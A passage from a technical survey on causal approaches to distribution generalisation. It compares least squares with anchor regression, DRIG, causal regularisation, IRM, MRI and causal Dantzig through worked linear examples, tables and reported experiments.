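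ERM therefore beats β* when 2δᵀρ^t is larger than δᵀΣ^tδ. On the training pool, the left side is exactly twice the right, because δ = Σ̄⁻¹ρ̄. If the new environment has the same Σ as the pool, ERM still beats β* as long as δᵀρ^t is more than half of δᵀρ̄. Usually Σ changes too, which changes this threshold.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* splits the risk in the same way for nonlinear predictors, with the structural function in place of Xᵀβ*.

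### Test risks for examples A and B

In example A, where X2 = bε + ν, ERM trained at b = 1 has coefficients (1, 0.5), so δ = (0, 0.5). If the strength of the confounding is b′ in the new environment, the formula gives

1 − b′ + (b′² + 1)/4 = (1 − b′/2)² + 1/4

In example B, where X2 = aY + ν, ERM trained at a = 1 has coefficients (0.5, 0.5), so δ = (−0.5, 0.5). At a new strength a′ its risk is

[(1 − a′)² + (2 − a′)² + 1]/4

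| Strength in the new environment (b′ or a′) | ERM, example A | ERM, example B | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

ERM has the lower risk for b′ between about 0.27 and 3.73 in example A, and for a′ between about 0.38 and 2.62 in example B. The confounding in example A can thus lose almost three-quarters of its strength before ERM has the higher risk. ERM also has the higher risk at very high strengths, because X2 then varies so much that a coefficient of 0.5 is too large.

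ERM does worse in Example B when the link disappears or reverses because it also reduces the weight on X1. At a′ = 0, the lower weight adds 0.25 to the risk, which is the whole difference between the two examples.

The average risk depends on how common such environments are, but the worst-case risk is the same however rare they are. If some new environments are like the training one and the rest have no link, ERM has the lower average risk when more than a third are like the training environment in example A, or more than half in example B. If the link reverses in the rest, these thresholds rise to three-quarters in A and five-sixths in B.

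### Example C: the bias can help more after a shift

In example C, where X = H + ν and Y = X + H + η, ERM estimates a slope of 1.5, while the structural slope is 1. No invariant predictor exists in this example, and the structural predictor's risk can change between environments.

Suppose first that someone sets X independently of H, as in a randomised trial, and gives it variance v. The covariance between X and the noise ε = H + η is then zero, so the bias can only increase the risk. ERM's risk is 2 + v/4, compared with 2 for the structural slope.

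Now suppose the link stays the same but the variance of H rises from 1 to 4. In the schooling example, this would be a region where family wealth varies more. ERM's risk is then 2.25 and the structural predictor's is 5. For any variance h, ERM's risk is 1.25 + h/4 and the structural predictor's is 1 + h, so ERM has lower risk whenever h is above 1/3.

ERM also does better when the mean of H shifts. If average family wealth rises by m, ERM's risk is 1.5 + m²/4, while the structural predictor's is 2 + m². ERM's risk is lower for every m because it uses more schooling as a sign of wealth, which partly corrects for the shift. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, a simulation in which the hidden confounder shifts and the structural coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

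### Why unlimited shifts make the risk unlimited

Write s² for the cost term δᵀΣ^tδ. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two variables' root mean squares, so δᵀρ^t lies between −σs and σs, and therefore

(s − σ)² ≤ R^t ≤ (s + σ)²

If s is more than 2σ, the biased predictor does worse than β* no matter how the features relate to the noise. If the features can vary without limit in the direction of δ, s and the risk are both unbounded. In example A, ERM has a risk of 250,001 in an environment that fixes X2 at 1,000, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor. Even a coefficient of 0.01 on X2 would give a risk of 101.

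The same inequality gives the size of the earlier bound on the distance between the best worst-case predictor and the structural function. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that if σ² is the same in every environment, the mean squared difference between the two is at most 4σ² in each.

A limit on the shifts helps only if we can express it in terms of quantities we can observe. The same paper constructs a family of models in which the scale of a hidden variable H has no effect on the training data. In the new environments, X is set to H times a multiplier from a known, limited range. X can still be arbitrarily large because the scale of H is unknown. For any slope other than the structural one, some model in the family fits the training distribution perfectly but makes that slope's worst-case risk exceed the best achievable by as much as we like.

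### The best predictor for limited shifts

Suppose that in example A we know that b′ will be between 0.5 and 1. A predictor X1 + cX2 has risk (1 − b′c)² + c², which gives these results:

| Coefficient of X2 | Risk at b′ = 1 | Risk at b′ = 0.5 | Worst case in the range | Risk at b′ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ERM trained at b = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.12 |
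| 0 (invariant predictor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coefficient of 0.4 has the lowest worst-case risk, because no other coefficient does better at b′ = 0.5. ERM would also converge to it if all its training data came from an environment with b = 0.5. Ignoring X2 as a precaution would increase the error considerably here, while using 0.4 improves only very slightly on ERM. If the range extended down to zero, the invariant predictor would be optimal, since X2 would then be pure noise in one of the environments.

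The last column shows the risk of assuming the wrong range of shifts. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* proves that if the assumed set includes every shift that can occur, the best predictor for that set does at least as well in the worst case as the structural function. If other shifts can occur, that predictor can do worse than the structural function.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the range. Three related methods use the differences between training environments to estimate which shifts are plausible, and then protect against larger shifts of the same kind. Each has a parameter that sets how much larger these shifts can be. The papers call it γ, but we write λ because γ already denotes the structural coefficient.

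### Anchor regression: larger shifts in the mean

Anchor regression uses an "anchor", a variable that influences the system but isn't influenced by it. The environment label is a common choice. For that choice, the method minimises

pooled risk + (λ − 1) · Σ π^e (mean error in environment e)²

At λ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, or linear ERM. A larger λ penalises models whose predictions are systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. As λ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental-variable regression with the anchor as the instrument. At λ = 0, it subtracts each environment's averages from X and Y before fitting.

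Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this penalised risk equals the highest risk over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the same directions as those the anchor causes in training, and their squared size is at most λ times the training average.

Their main example is a variant of the schooling model. The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H and the noise terms have variance 1, and

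X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The fitted slope is 1 + 2/(λ + 2). New environments replace A by a fixed shift:

| Shift in X | Least squares (slope 1.67) | Anchor regression, λ = 5 (slope 1.29) | Structural (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |

With λ = 5, the slope of 1.29 has the lowest worst-case risk for shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24). It has lower risk than the structural slope for shifts of up to about 3.46, while least squares does so only for shifts of up to 2.

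The theorem requires linear equations, additive shifts, and noise with the same distribution in every environment. Unlike an instrument, the anchor may also affect Y or the hidden confounder directly. In that case the limit for large λ may not equal the structural coefficient, but the worst-case guarantee still holds.

If the data are Gaussian, λ also determines which percentile of the risk across values of the anchor is minimised, an interpretation that doesn't require a causal model. Setting λ to 3.84, for example, minimises the 95th percentile.

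Anchor regression can only use differences in averages between environments. In examples A and B, every variable has mean zero in every environment, so every linear predictor has a mean error of zero in each one. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the ERM solution for any λ.

### DRIG: larger shifts in the variance

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that also uses differences in variance, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

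lowest risk in any environment + λ · (average risk − lowest risk)

where the average is over the training environments. At λ = 0 this is least squares in the easiest environment, which serves as a reference, and at λ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data.

Suppose the confounded graph has Y = X1 + ε and X2 = ε + N, where X1 and ε have variance 1. N has variance 1 in one training environment and 3 in the other. DRIG then gives X1 a coefficient of 1 and X2 a coefficient of 1/(2 + λ). The resulting predictor is the best linear predictor for an environment where N has variance 1 + λ, and it has the lowest possible worst-case risk when the variance of N can take any value up to 1 + λ.

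| Variance of N in the new environment | ERM on pooled data (coefficient 1/3) | DRIG, λ = 5 (coefficient 1/7) | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 1 |

DRIG does better than the invariant predictor up to a variance of 6, the limit for λ = 5. Anchor regression would again give the same coefficient as ERM, because only the variance differs.

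Shen and colleagues prove the general version for linear structural equation models. Let S^e be the matrix of average squares and products of all the noise terms in environment e, and S⁰ the same matrix in the reference environment. With weights ω^e that sum to one, DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk over all environments whose noise matrix is no larger than

S⁰ + λ Σ ω^e (S^e − S⁰)

"No larger" means that no weighted sum of the noise terms has a mean square above the bound given by this matrix. The shifts may affect Y and hidden variables as well as the features. When the environments differ only by additive shifts in the mean and one is an unshifted reference, DRIG and anchor regression are the same method.

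The structural coefficients must be the same in every environment, and the reference environment must have the smallest noise matrix. Neither of our main examples meets these conditions when the link changes. In example A, changing b alters the covariance between ε and the noise in X2 but not the variance of ε, so neither environment has the smaller matrix. In example B, changing a changes a structural coefficient. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker version of the reference condition, in which a group of environments with small shifts replaces the single reference.

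The limit for large λ is the structural coefficient if the interventions vary all the features sufficiently and do not act directly on Y or the hidden variables. The worst-case guarantee holds without these conditions.

### Causal regularisation: any two environments

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, which needs neither the reference environment nor the linear equations. It requires only two training environments in which the variables have finite averages of squares and products. The predictor is still linear, but it can use transformed features such as splines.

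They start from the difference between a predictor's risks in the two environments. This difference is a quadratic function of the coefficients, which may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They flip the downward directions so that the function becomes a bowl, with its lowest point where the original function was flat. The method then minimises

average risk in the two environments + (λ/2) · (height above the bottom of the bowl)

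and this sum is exactly the highest risk over a set of environments that grows with λ. At λ = 0 the method is least squares with the two environments weighted equally. As λ grows, the solution moves to the bottom of the bowl.

Whether that limit is a good one depends on ρ, the error-feature covariance. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the limit is the structural coefficient if ρ and the mean of Y given its causes are the same in both environments, and the features' second moments differ in every direction. The environments in the DRIG example have the same ρ, since only the variance of N differs. The coefficient of X2 in that example is 1/(3 + λ), which shrinks to its structural value of zero as λ grows.

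In example A, ρ changes with b. If the training environments have b = 0.5 and b = 1, the coefficient of X2 starts at 0.46 and rises towards 0.67 as λ grows, which moves the predictor further from the invariant one than ERM is. At that limit the worst-case formula gives a risk of 0.72, but the predictor's risk in the training environment with b = 0.5 is 0.89. The theorem is still correct, because its set doesn't contain that environment. The set also doesn't contain an environment with b′ = 0, however large λ is. It extends the observed differences in a direction where X2 becomes more informative, but the danger in this example is that X2 becomes less informative.

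| | Anchor regression | DRIG | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences it uses | Means | Means, variances and covariances | All second moments |
| Least squares on pooled data | λ = 1 | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
| Main assumptions | Linear equations, additive shifts, unchanged noise | Linear equations with fixed coefficients, a reference environment | Two environments with finite second moments |
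| Large λ gives the structural coefficient if | The anchor is a valid, sufficiently rich instrument | Only the features are shifted, in enough directions | ρ and the mean of Y given its causes don't change, and the features vary enough |

Weaker assumptions make a guarantee easier to obtain, but they don't ensure that it covers the environments that matter.

### Results on real data

Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, treating each day as a separate environment. Compared with least squares, anchor regression with λ close to 2 reduced the 90th percentile of the daily error by about 10%. Values of λ below 1 worked best on the easiest days. The theory predicts this trade-off between lower errors on bad days and slightly higher errors on good ones.

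Shen and colleagues tested their methods on gene activity in human retinal cells, as did Berarducci and colleagues. Both groups predicted one gene's activity from that of nine others, and the new environments came from experiments that altered different genes. Shen and colleagues selected the 50 test environments in which least squares, fitted to unaltered cells, did worst. DRIG's worst-case error in these environments fell as λ rose, levelled off once λ passed about 5, and was generally lower than anchor regression's. This supports the theory for large shifts, but selecting environments this way favours any method that departs from the least-squares baseline.

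Berarducci and colleagues also tested on all 417 environments that they had not trained on, and the result was less favourable to causal regularisation. With the full training data of 12,605 cells, ordinary least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of these environments. Most of the differences were small, but causal regularisation was much better in a minority of environments. With only 100 cells per training environment, least squares had the lower error in just 22.8%.

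This result is surprising, because more data removes sampling error and leaves only the asymptotic bias. Berarducci and colleagues point out that many test environments were close to the training data, where a precisely estimated least-squares model is hard to beat. Their choice of λ may also have contributed, because they used cross-validation to minimise the height above the bottom of the bowl in held-out data rather than the prediction error.

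They also tried to recover known causes in a physical device with lamps and light sensors. Causal regularisation correctly dismissed 68% of the features that were not causes, compared with 64% for least squares, but it detected slightly fewer of the true causes. None of the features were effects of the target, so there was no anti-causal bias to remove.

Hospital data are closer to the use that motivates these methods. Shen and colleagues predicted heart rates in intensive care, training on 784 patient records from four US regions and testing on 67 from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than pooled least squares, but anchor regression did not improve on it. The test set was small, and the data violated DRIG's reference condition.

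*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study. It used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents and tested each model on a database not used to train it. It also extended anchor regression to boosted decision trees, for which no comparable guarantee exists. In predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the boosted version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% for four of the databases and by about 3% for the database from a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine.

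These gains look small, so Londschien and colleagues also measured them by the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from scratch. For some databases, anchor regression about doubled that number. The gains also persisted when they used diagnosis codes as anchors, even though doctors assign these codes at the end of a stay, which violates the assumption that nothing in the system influences the anchor.

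Cross-validation that left out one database at a time usually picked a λ between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for ordinary adult wards but too low for the most unusual hospitals. Choosing λ by the worst error would not have solved this, because some hospitals are harder to predict than others. The theory assumes that these differences don't exist, but they were much larger than the gains from anchor regression.

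A small amount of local data can help more than choosing the right λ. For the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 of its own patients predicted creatinine as well as the anchor models trained on the six main databases.

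## Can training on several labelled environments recover the invariant predictor?

It can in some cases. If we know which environment each example came from, we can look for relations that stay fixed across environments. In linear models, several methods use this to recover the invariant predictor exactly. Each method assumes that a particular quantity is the same in every environment. When that assumption is wrong, the method can do worse than ERM, even with unlimited data.

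### IRM's two-level problem

IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ and a final predictor w that uses Φ's output. Arjovsky and colleagues require a single w that is the best choice on top of Φ in every training environment at once. Among the pairs that meet this requirement, IRM picks the one with the lowest training risk:

minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: in each training environment e, no other final predictor has a lower risk on top of Φ

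With squared error, the best w is the mean of Y given Φ(X). The constraint therefore requires this mean to be the same function in every environment, at least for values of Φ(X) that the environments share. A representation that keeps only the cause X1 satisfies the constraint, but a constant one can too, which is why IRM also minimises the risk.

The problem has two levels because checking one candidate Φ means fitting a separate w in each environment. That is too slow for training a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty.

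"Invariant Risk Minimization" first considers penalising the distance between w and each environment's own best final predictor. This fails for a representation such as (X1, cX2), where c scales X2. As c shrinks, each environment's best w puts an ever larger weight on cX2, so the penalty grows without limit and then drops suddenly to zero at c = 0. The paper instead measures how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution, a quantity that changes smoothly with c.

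That penalty has a loophole. Making Φ's output smaller and w larger by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the penalty. They close it by fixing w, and prove that for linear predictors it is enough to fix w at the number 1. Φ is then the whole predictor f, and IRM minimises

Σ [R^e(f) + λ · (derivative of R^e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the risk in environment e. With squared error it equals 2E^e[f(X)(f(X) − Y)], so the penalty is zero when

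E^e[f(X)Y] = E^e[f(X)²] in every training environment

### Why ERM's solution violates the constraint

In example B, Y = X1 + ε and X2 = aY + ν. Suppose that two hospitals of equal size have a = 1 and a = 0.5. ERM on the pooled data converges to coefficients of 0.67 for X1 and 0.44 for X2. Multiplying this model's predictions by 0.95 would minimise the risk in the first hospital, and the best multiplier in the second is 1.07. The derivatives of the two hospitals' risks with respect to the multiplier, evaluated at 1, are 0.15 and −0.15. They cancel in the pooled data because ERM minimises the pooled risk, but IRM squares each derivative before adding them, so its penalty is positive.

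The invariant predictor meets the constraint in both hospitals. Unfortunately, so do two others:

| Predictor | Coefficients of X1 and X2 | Meets the constraint | Pooled training risk | Risk at a = 0 | Risk at a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.67, 0.44) | No | 0.67 | 1.31 | 2.89 |
| Invariant | (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | (0, 0.67) | Yes | 1 | 2.44 | 6 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

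X2 alone passes because the slope of Y on X2, 2a/(2a² + 1), happens to be 2/3 in both hospitals. Other pairs of values of a usually allow a false solution too. For example, a = 1 and a = 2 allow one with coefficients of −0.5 and 0.5.

With equal weights, the false solution and the invariant predictor have the same training risk. If the hospital with a = 1 supplies 60% of the records, the false solution's risk falls to 0.93, so IRM selects it. The selected model does not use the cause of Y and does much worse than ERM when X2's link to Y disappears.

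Adding a third hospital with any other value of a rules out predictors that give X2 some weight. For such a predictor, the conditions in two hospitals with strengths a and a′ together imply β1 + (a + a′)β2 = 1, which can't hold for two different values of a′. In general, each environment adds one equation. With ten features and four environments, the predictors that satisfy the constraint typically form a six-dimensional family, and IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk.

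### What Proposition 5 guarantees

Ahuja and colleagues give conditions under which only predictors close to the target remain. Their Proposition 5 uses squared error and the same linear model as Proposition 17. It lets the average squared derivative be as large as a slack τ (τ/2 when estimated from data). The result is:

*With more than (16L′⁴/τ²) · ln(2|H|/δ) training examples, every IRM solution is within √τ of β\*, with probability at least 1 − δ.*

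With a thousand candidate models, L′ = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 17,000 examples guarantee a distance of at most 0.32 from β*, and 1.7 million guarantee 0.1. Halving the guaranteed distance takes sixteen times as much data. This is slow, but ERM's distance from β* does not shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

The idea of the proof is geometric. If a candidate differs from β* by x, the gradient of its risk in environment e is twice

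Σ^e x − ρ^e

where Σ^e is the second-moment matrix and ρ^e the error-feature covariance. IRM's constraint requires the candidate's coefficient vector to be perpendicular to this gradient in every environment. If the gradients together span all n dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. So a candidate far from β* can't pass unless it is zero.

This explains the two main assumptions. The candidate set must include β* and exclude every predictor whose squared length is below some ω, which removes the zero predictor. The environments must also differ enough for the gradients to span the space whenever x has a squared length of at least τ. More precisely, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the outer products of the vectors Σ^e x − ρ^e must be at least 1/(4π_min ω), where π_min is a lower limit related to the environments' shares of the data. (The statement of the assumption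 omits ω, but the proof uses it.)

Arjovsky and colleagues give a version for unlimited data that requires the gradients to span the space for every nonzero x. It needs more than 2n − 1 environments, so ten features would require at least 20. They prove that the spanning condition then holds for all but a measure-zero set of covariance matrices.

Simple structural models can belong to that exceptional set. In example B, if only a varies, x = (1, 0) gives the same vector, (1, 0), in every hospital, so the gradients don't span both dimensions however many hospitals there are. IRM still finds the invariant predictor in this case with three hospitals, but that doesn't follow from Proposition 5.

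The assumption also limits how small τ can be. Since ε is independent of the causes, the vectors ρ^e have no component in the causes' direction, and the gradients' spread in that direction shrinks as x shrinks. For any fixed set of environments, the eigenvalue condition therefore fails once τ is small enough, and the sample-size formula is valid only for τ above that level.

The penalty is also difficult to analyse statistically, because it contains the square of an average and the usual sampling bounds apply to plain averages. Ahuja and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing the examples within each environment and multiplying the two derivatives in each pair. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the squared average.

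Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai pointed out an error in an earlier version of the proof. Ahuja and colleagues corrected it in an erratum and report that their main findings have not changed. They could not extend Proposition 5 to cross-entropy loss, so it does not cover classifiers trained in the usual way.

Proposition 6 extends the result to polynomial models of degree p by treating products of features as new features. The sample-size formula looks the same, but the number of environments must grow in proportion to n^p. Ten features have 65 distinct products of degree at most two and 285 of degree at most three. By the 2n − 1 rule, quadratic and cubic models would therefore need at least 130 and 570 environments, which is more than most collections of hospital data have.

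### Failures with nonlinear models

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski studied a model in which the label generates both the stable and the spurious features. They found that if the number of environments does not exceed the number of spurious features, a linear predictor that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

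Their result for nonlinear representations is more worrying. They constructed a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data and ERM's solution elsewhere. Its penalty is close to zero because it differs from the invariant predictor only where there are hardly any training examples. In a new environment whose features mostly lie outside the training range, it makes the same errors as ERM.

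The environments also need to overlap. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of one environment with photographs of birds and another with sketches. If even the ideal representation puts photographs and sketches in separate regions, the environments share no values of the representation at which to compare the mean of Y, so the constraint has no effect.

Kamath and colleagues (2021) identified a different problem, a gap between the original constraint and the penalty that replaces it. The constraint concerns the mean of Y at every value of the prediction, but the penalty checks only one average per environment, so errors can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 1 for half the patients and 2 for the other half:

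| | Mean of Y where the model predicts 1 | Mean of Y where it predicts 2 | Average of f(X)(Y − f(X)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Hospital 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0 |

The penalty is zero in both hospitals, even though the predictions are wrong everywhere, in opposite directions. Kamath and colleagues showed that IRM can do worse than ERM for this reason, even in problems with two binary features. The gap doesn't arise for linear predictors with mean-zero Gaussian data, because the mean of Y is then proportional to the prediction, so one average determines the slope. The false solution in example B came from having too few environments.

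### The reply of Huh and Baidya

In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya trace the gap to the form of the constraint. IRM requires E^e[f(X)Y] to equal E^e[f(X)²] within each environment separately. Because E^e[f(X)²] can vary between environments, the constraint doesn't force E^e[f(X)Y] to be the same across them.

They propose a constraint that does compare them, called MRI. It requires the average prediction among cases with the same Y to be equal across environments. The practical version is

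E^e[f(X)Y] is the same in every training environment

For linear predictors, these conditions are linear in the coefficients, so the problem has no false local solutions. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI gives the spurious features no weight if there are more environments than spurious features and the averages of X2·Y vary in enough directions. In our two hospitals, E[f(X)Y] is β1 + 2aβ2, which is the same in both only if β2 = 0. MRI therefore finds the invariant predictor here, which IRM was not guaranteed to do.

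They also studied a regression with one stable feature, one spurious feature and two environments. Four predictors satisfied IRM's constraint exactly: the invariant one, the zero predictor and two that used the spurious feature. One of those two had a lower training risk than the invariant predictor. Gradient descent from different starting points usually failed to reach the invariant predictor.

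However, some of IRM's failures come from the optimisation. A penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Increasing the weight makes training unstable, and on image data it often drove IRM to the zero predictor. An augmented Lagrangian needs only a moderate penalty because it also gradually adjusts a multiplier for each constraint, and using one greatly improved IRM's results.

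MRI is stricter than IRM because it requires the distributions of Y and of the stable features to be the same in every environment. If one hospital has older patients than another, and age is a cause of Y, MRI may reject age.

### Subtracting one environment from another

A further approach removes the bias by subtraction. In any environment of a linear model,

E^e[XY] = E^e[XXᵀ]β* + ρ^e

Let Z_Δ be the difference between two environments in E[XY], and G_Δ the difference in E[XXᵀ]. If ρ^e is the same in both, it cancels, and

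β* = G_Δ⁻¹Z_Δ

Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed this estimator in *Causal Dantzig* (2019). ERM is unbiased only if the pooled ρ is zero, whereas the causal Dantzig only requires ρ to be the same in every environment. This holds when the environments differ by independent shifts or noise added to the features, while the equation for Y and the hidden variables stay the same.

Training on several labelled environments can recover a structural coefficient even when no invariant predictor exists. In example C, a hidden H affects both X = H + ν and Y = X + H + η. Suppose H has variance 1 in both regions, while the variance of ν is 1 in one and 3 in the other. E[X²] rises from 2 to 4 and E[XY] from 3 to 5. Dividing the change in E[XY] by the change in E[X²] gives (5 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1, the true coefficient of X. If the variance of H rises from 1 to 4 instead, and the variance of ν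 stays at 1, ρ also changes and the estimate is (9 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2, which is wrong.

When ρ changes by ρ_Δ, the estimate is off by G_Δ⁻¹ρ_Δ. In example B, ρ is (0, a), so a change in a violates the assumption that ρ stays fixed. The estimator then returns (2, 0), which correctly drops X2 but doubles the coefficient of X1. Adding more hospitals would not reveal the error, because every pair gives the same estimate.

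We compare the methods on four pairs of environments with unlimited data. The second row is the example in which Arjovsky and colleagues vary only the noise variance σ².

| What differs between the two environments | Target | ERM | IRM | MRI | Causal Dantzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example B: a is 1 or 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.44) | (1, 0) or (0, 0.67) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| X1 and ε have variance σ², which is 10 or 20; X2 is Y plus noise | (1, 0) | (0.06, 0.94) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
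| X2 = ε + N: N has variance 1 or 3, and X1 has variance 1 or 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.33) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.33) | (1, 0) |
| Example C: ν has variance 1 or 3 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No method is right in every row. IRM returns zero in example C because the regression slope is 1.5 in one region and 1.25 in the other, and only the zero predictor satisfies both constraints. In the third row, MRI drops the cause, whose variance changes, and keeps the spurious feature, whose average product with Y stays the same. Choosing between the methods requires knowing which parts of the system change between environments, and the environment labels don't provide that information.

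### Can a computer find the invariant features in reasonable time?

Even if the data identify the invariant features, finding them may take too much computation. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a family of problems to show this. Each has many features Z, and only a hidden combination of a few of them predicts Y. They then add one spurious feature which, like X2 in example B, is an effect of Y whose strength varies between environments.

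An exhaustive search can find the combination from a number of examples that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but its running time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that came close to the right answer would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard. They motivate this assumption with the planted-clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but they do not derive it from a standard assumption.

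The theorem is less about spurious features than the paper's title suggests. The spurious feature is a separate column in these problems, and deleting it would still leave the task of finding the combination hidden in Z. The difficulty is therefore in finding any predictive relation at all. This difficulty also need not arise in ordinary linear regression. Zhou and colleagues note that the task can be easy when each feature's covariance with Y reveals the combination.

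Their statistical results are more directly useful. They consider d Gaussian features, of which k dimensions are stable and the rest are effects of Y with varying strength. Let D measure how much the spurious features' averages, given the stable ones, differ between environments. The number of examples needed per environment is then proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × D²)

Well below this threshold, no method can reliably recover the stable features. Halving D quadruples the data required, and at D = 0 no amount of data is enough. The formula assumes that the environments vary along every spurious direction, which requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions.

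Their test for invariance is also stricter than IRM's because it compares the whole distribution of Y given the features. It would reject the false solution in example B, whose risk is 0.67 in one hospital and 1.33 in the other. But it would also reject the correct predictor if the noise in Y differed between hospitals.

In simulations with 20 features, raising D from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones. They suggest checking variety by comparing each feature's correlation with Y across environments. This check is sensible but can miss a spurious feature. In the example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, X2 is spurious, but its correlation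 with Y barely changes, from 0.976 to 0.988.

### Bounding the risk with a causal diagram

Even if the training environments don't determine the best predictor, causal knowledge can still put an upper bound on a given predictor's risk in a new environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) assumes that the analyst has a causal diagram and knows which variables' mechanisms may differ between each training environment and the new one. It then calculates the highest risk the predictor could have in any new environment consistent with the diagram and the training data.

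The calculation is simplest when X and Y are binary. However complicated the hidden influences are, each case belongs to one of four types: Y is always 0, Y is always 1, Y copies X, or Y is the reverse of X. Combined with the two values of X, this gives eight probabilities per environment. These must reproduce the data in each training environment, and environments that share the mechanism for Y must have the same proportions of the four types. A computer then searches for the probabilities that maximise the predictor's risk in the new environment, and this maximum is an upper bound on the risk. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the bound is tight for discrete variables, meaning that no smaller upper bound would be valid. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and prove that the bound is still tight in the limit of infinite data.

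They also use the method to train predictors. Their algorithm, causal robust optimisation (CRO), finds the worst possible environment for the current predictor, generates data from it, and retrains the predictor to do well on all the environments generated so far. With unlimited data, it converges to the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk that the diagram and the data allow.

One of their examples shows why this need not be the regression on the causes. Y depends on ten causes and some noise, W is related to that noise in an unstable way, and Z is an effect of Y whose mechanism never changes:

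| Features used | Error in the two training environments | Error in one new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

In the worst environment consistent with the diagram, the first classifier's error reaches 90%. CRO chose the classifier that uses only Z, whose worst-case error is 5%. On coloured digits, CRO's worst-case error was 25%, the same as for a classifier without access to colour. IRM's was 65%, but CRO had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the causal diagram and IRM was not.

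The guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. If the analyst wrongly marks a mechanism as fixed, the true risk can exceed the bound. The neural-network version also has to find the worst environment by numerical search, and if the search misses it, the reported bound will be too low.

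## Do more data, larger models or more varied data remove the bias in experiments?

Giving ERM more data, a larger model or more varied data would be simpler than multi-environment training, which needs labelled environments and a new method. In experiments with confounded or anti-causal features, more data does not remove the bias, and a larger model can create it. More varied data helps if it weakens the average link between the spurious feature and the target. The evidence on large pretrained models is less specific because studies rarely identify what caused the correlations these models rely on.

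### Four versions of Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST adds a spurious feature, colour, to the MNIST digits. In the original version, designed by Arjovsky and colleagues, colour is an effect of the label. Ahuja and colleagues added confounded, hybrid and covariate-shift versions.

The anti-causal and confounded versions share the first two steps of a recipe:

Y_g = 1 if the digit is 5 or more, and 0 otherwise

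Y = Y_g ⊕ N

C = Y ⊕ N^e (anti-causal) or C = N ⊕ N^e (confounded)

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. N is 1 with probability 0.25, so a quarter of the labels are wrong. C is the colour, 0 for red and 1 for green. N^e adds noise to the colour at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

In the anti-causal version, colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training set and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. In the confounded version, colour indicates whether the label is wrong. The confounder is N, which affects both the label and the colour. In the hybrid, each image's colour follows the anti-causal equation with probability 0.8 and the confounded one otherwise.

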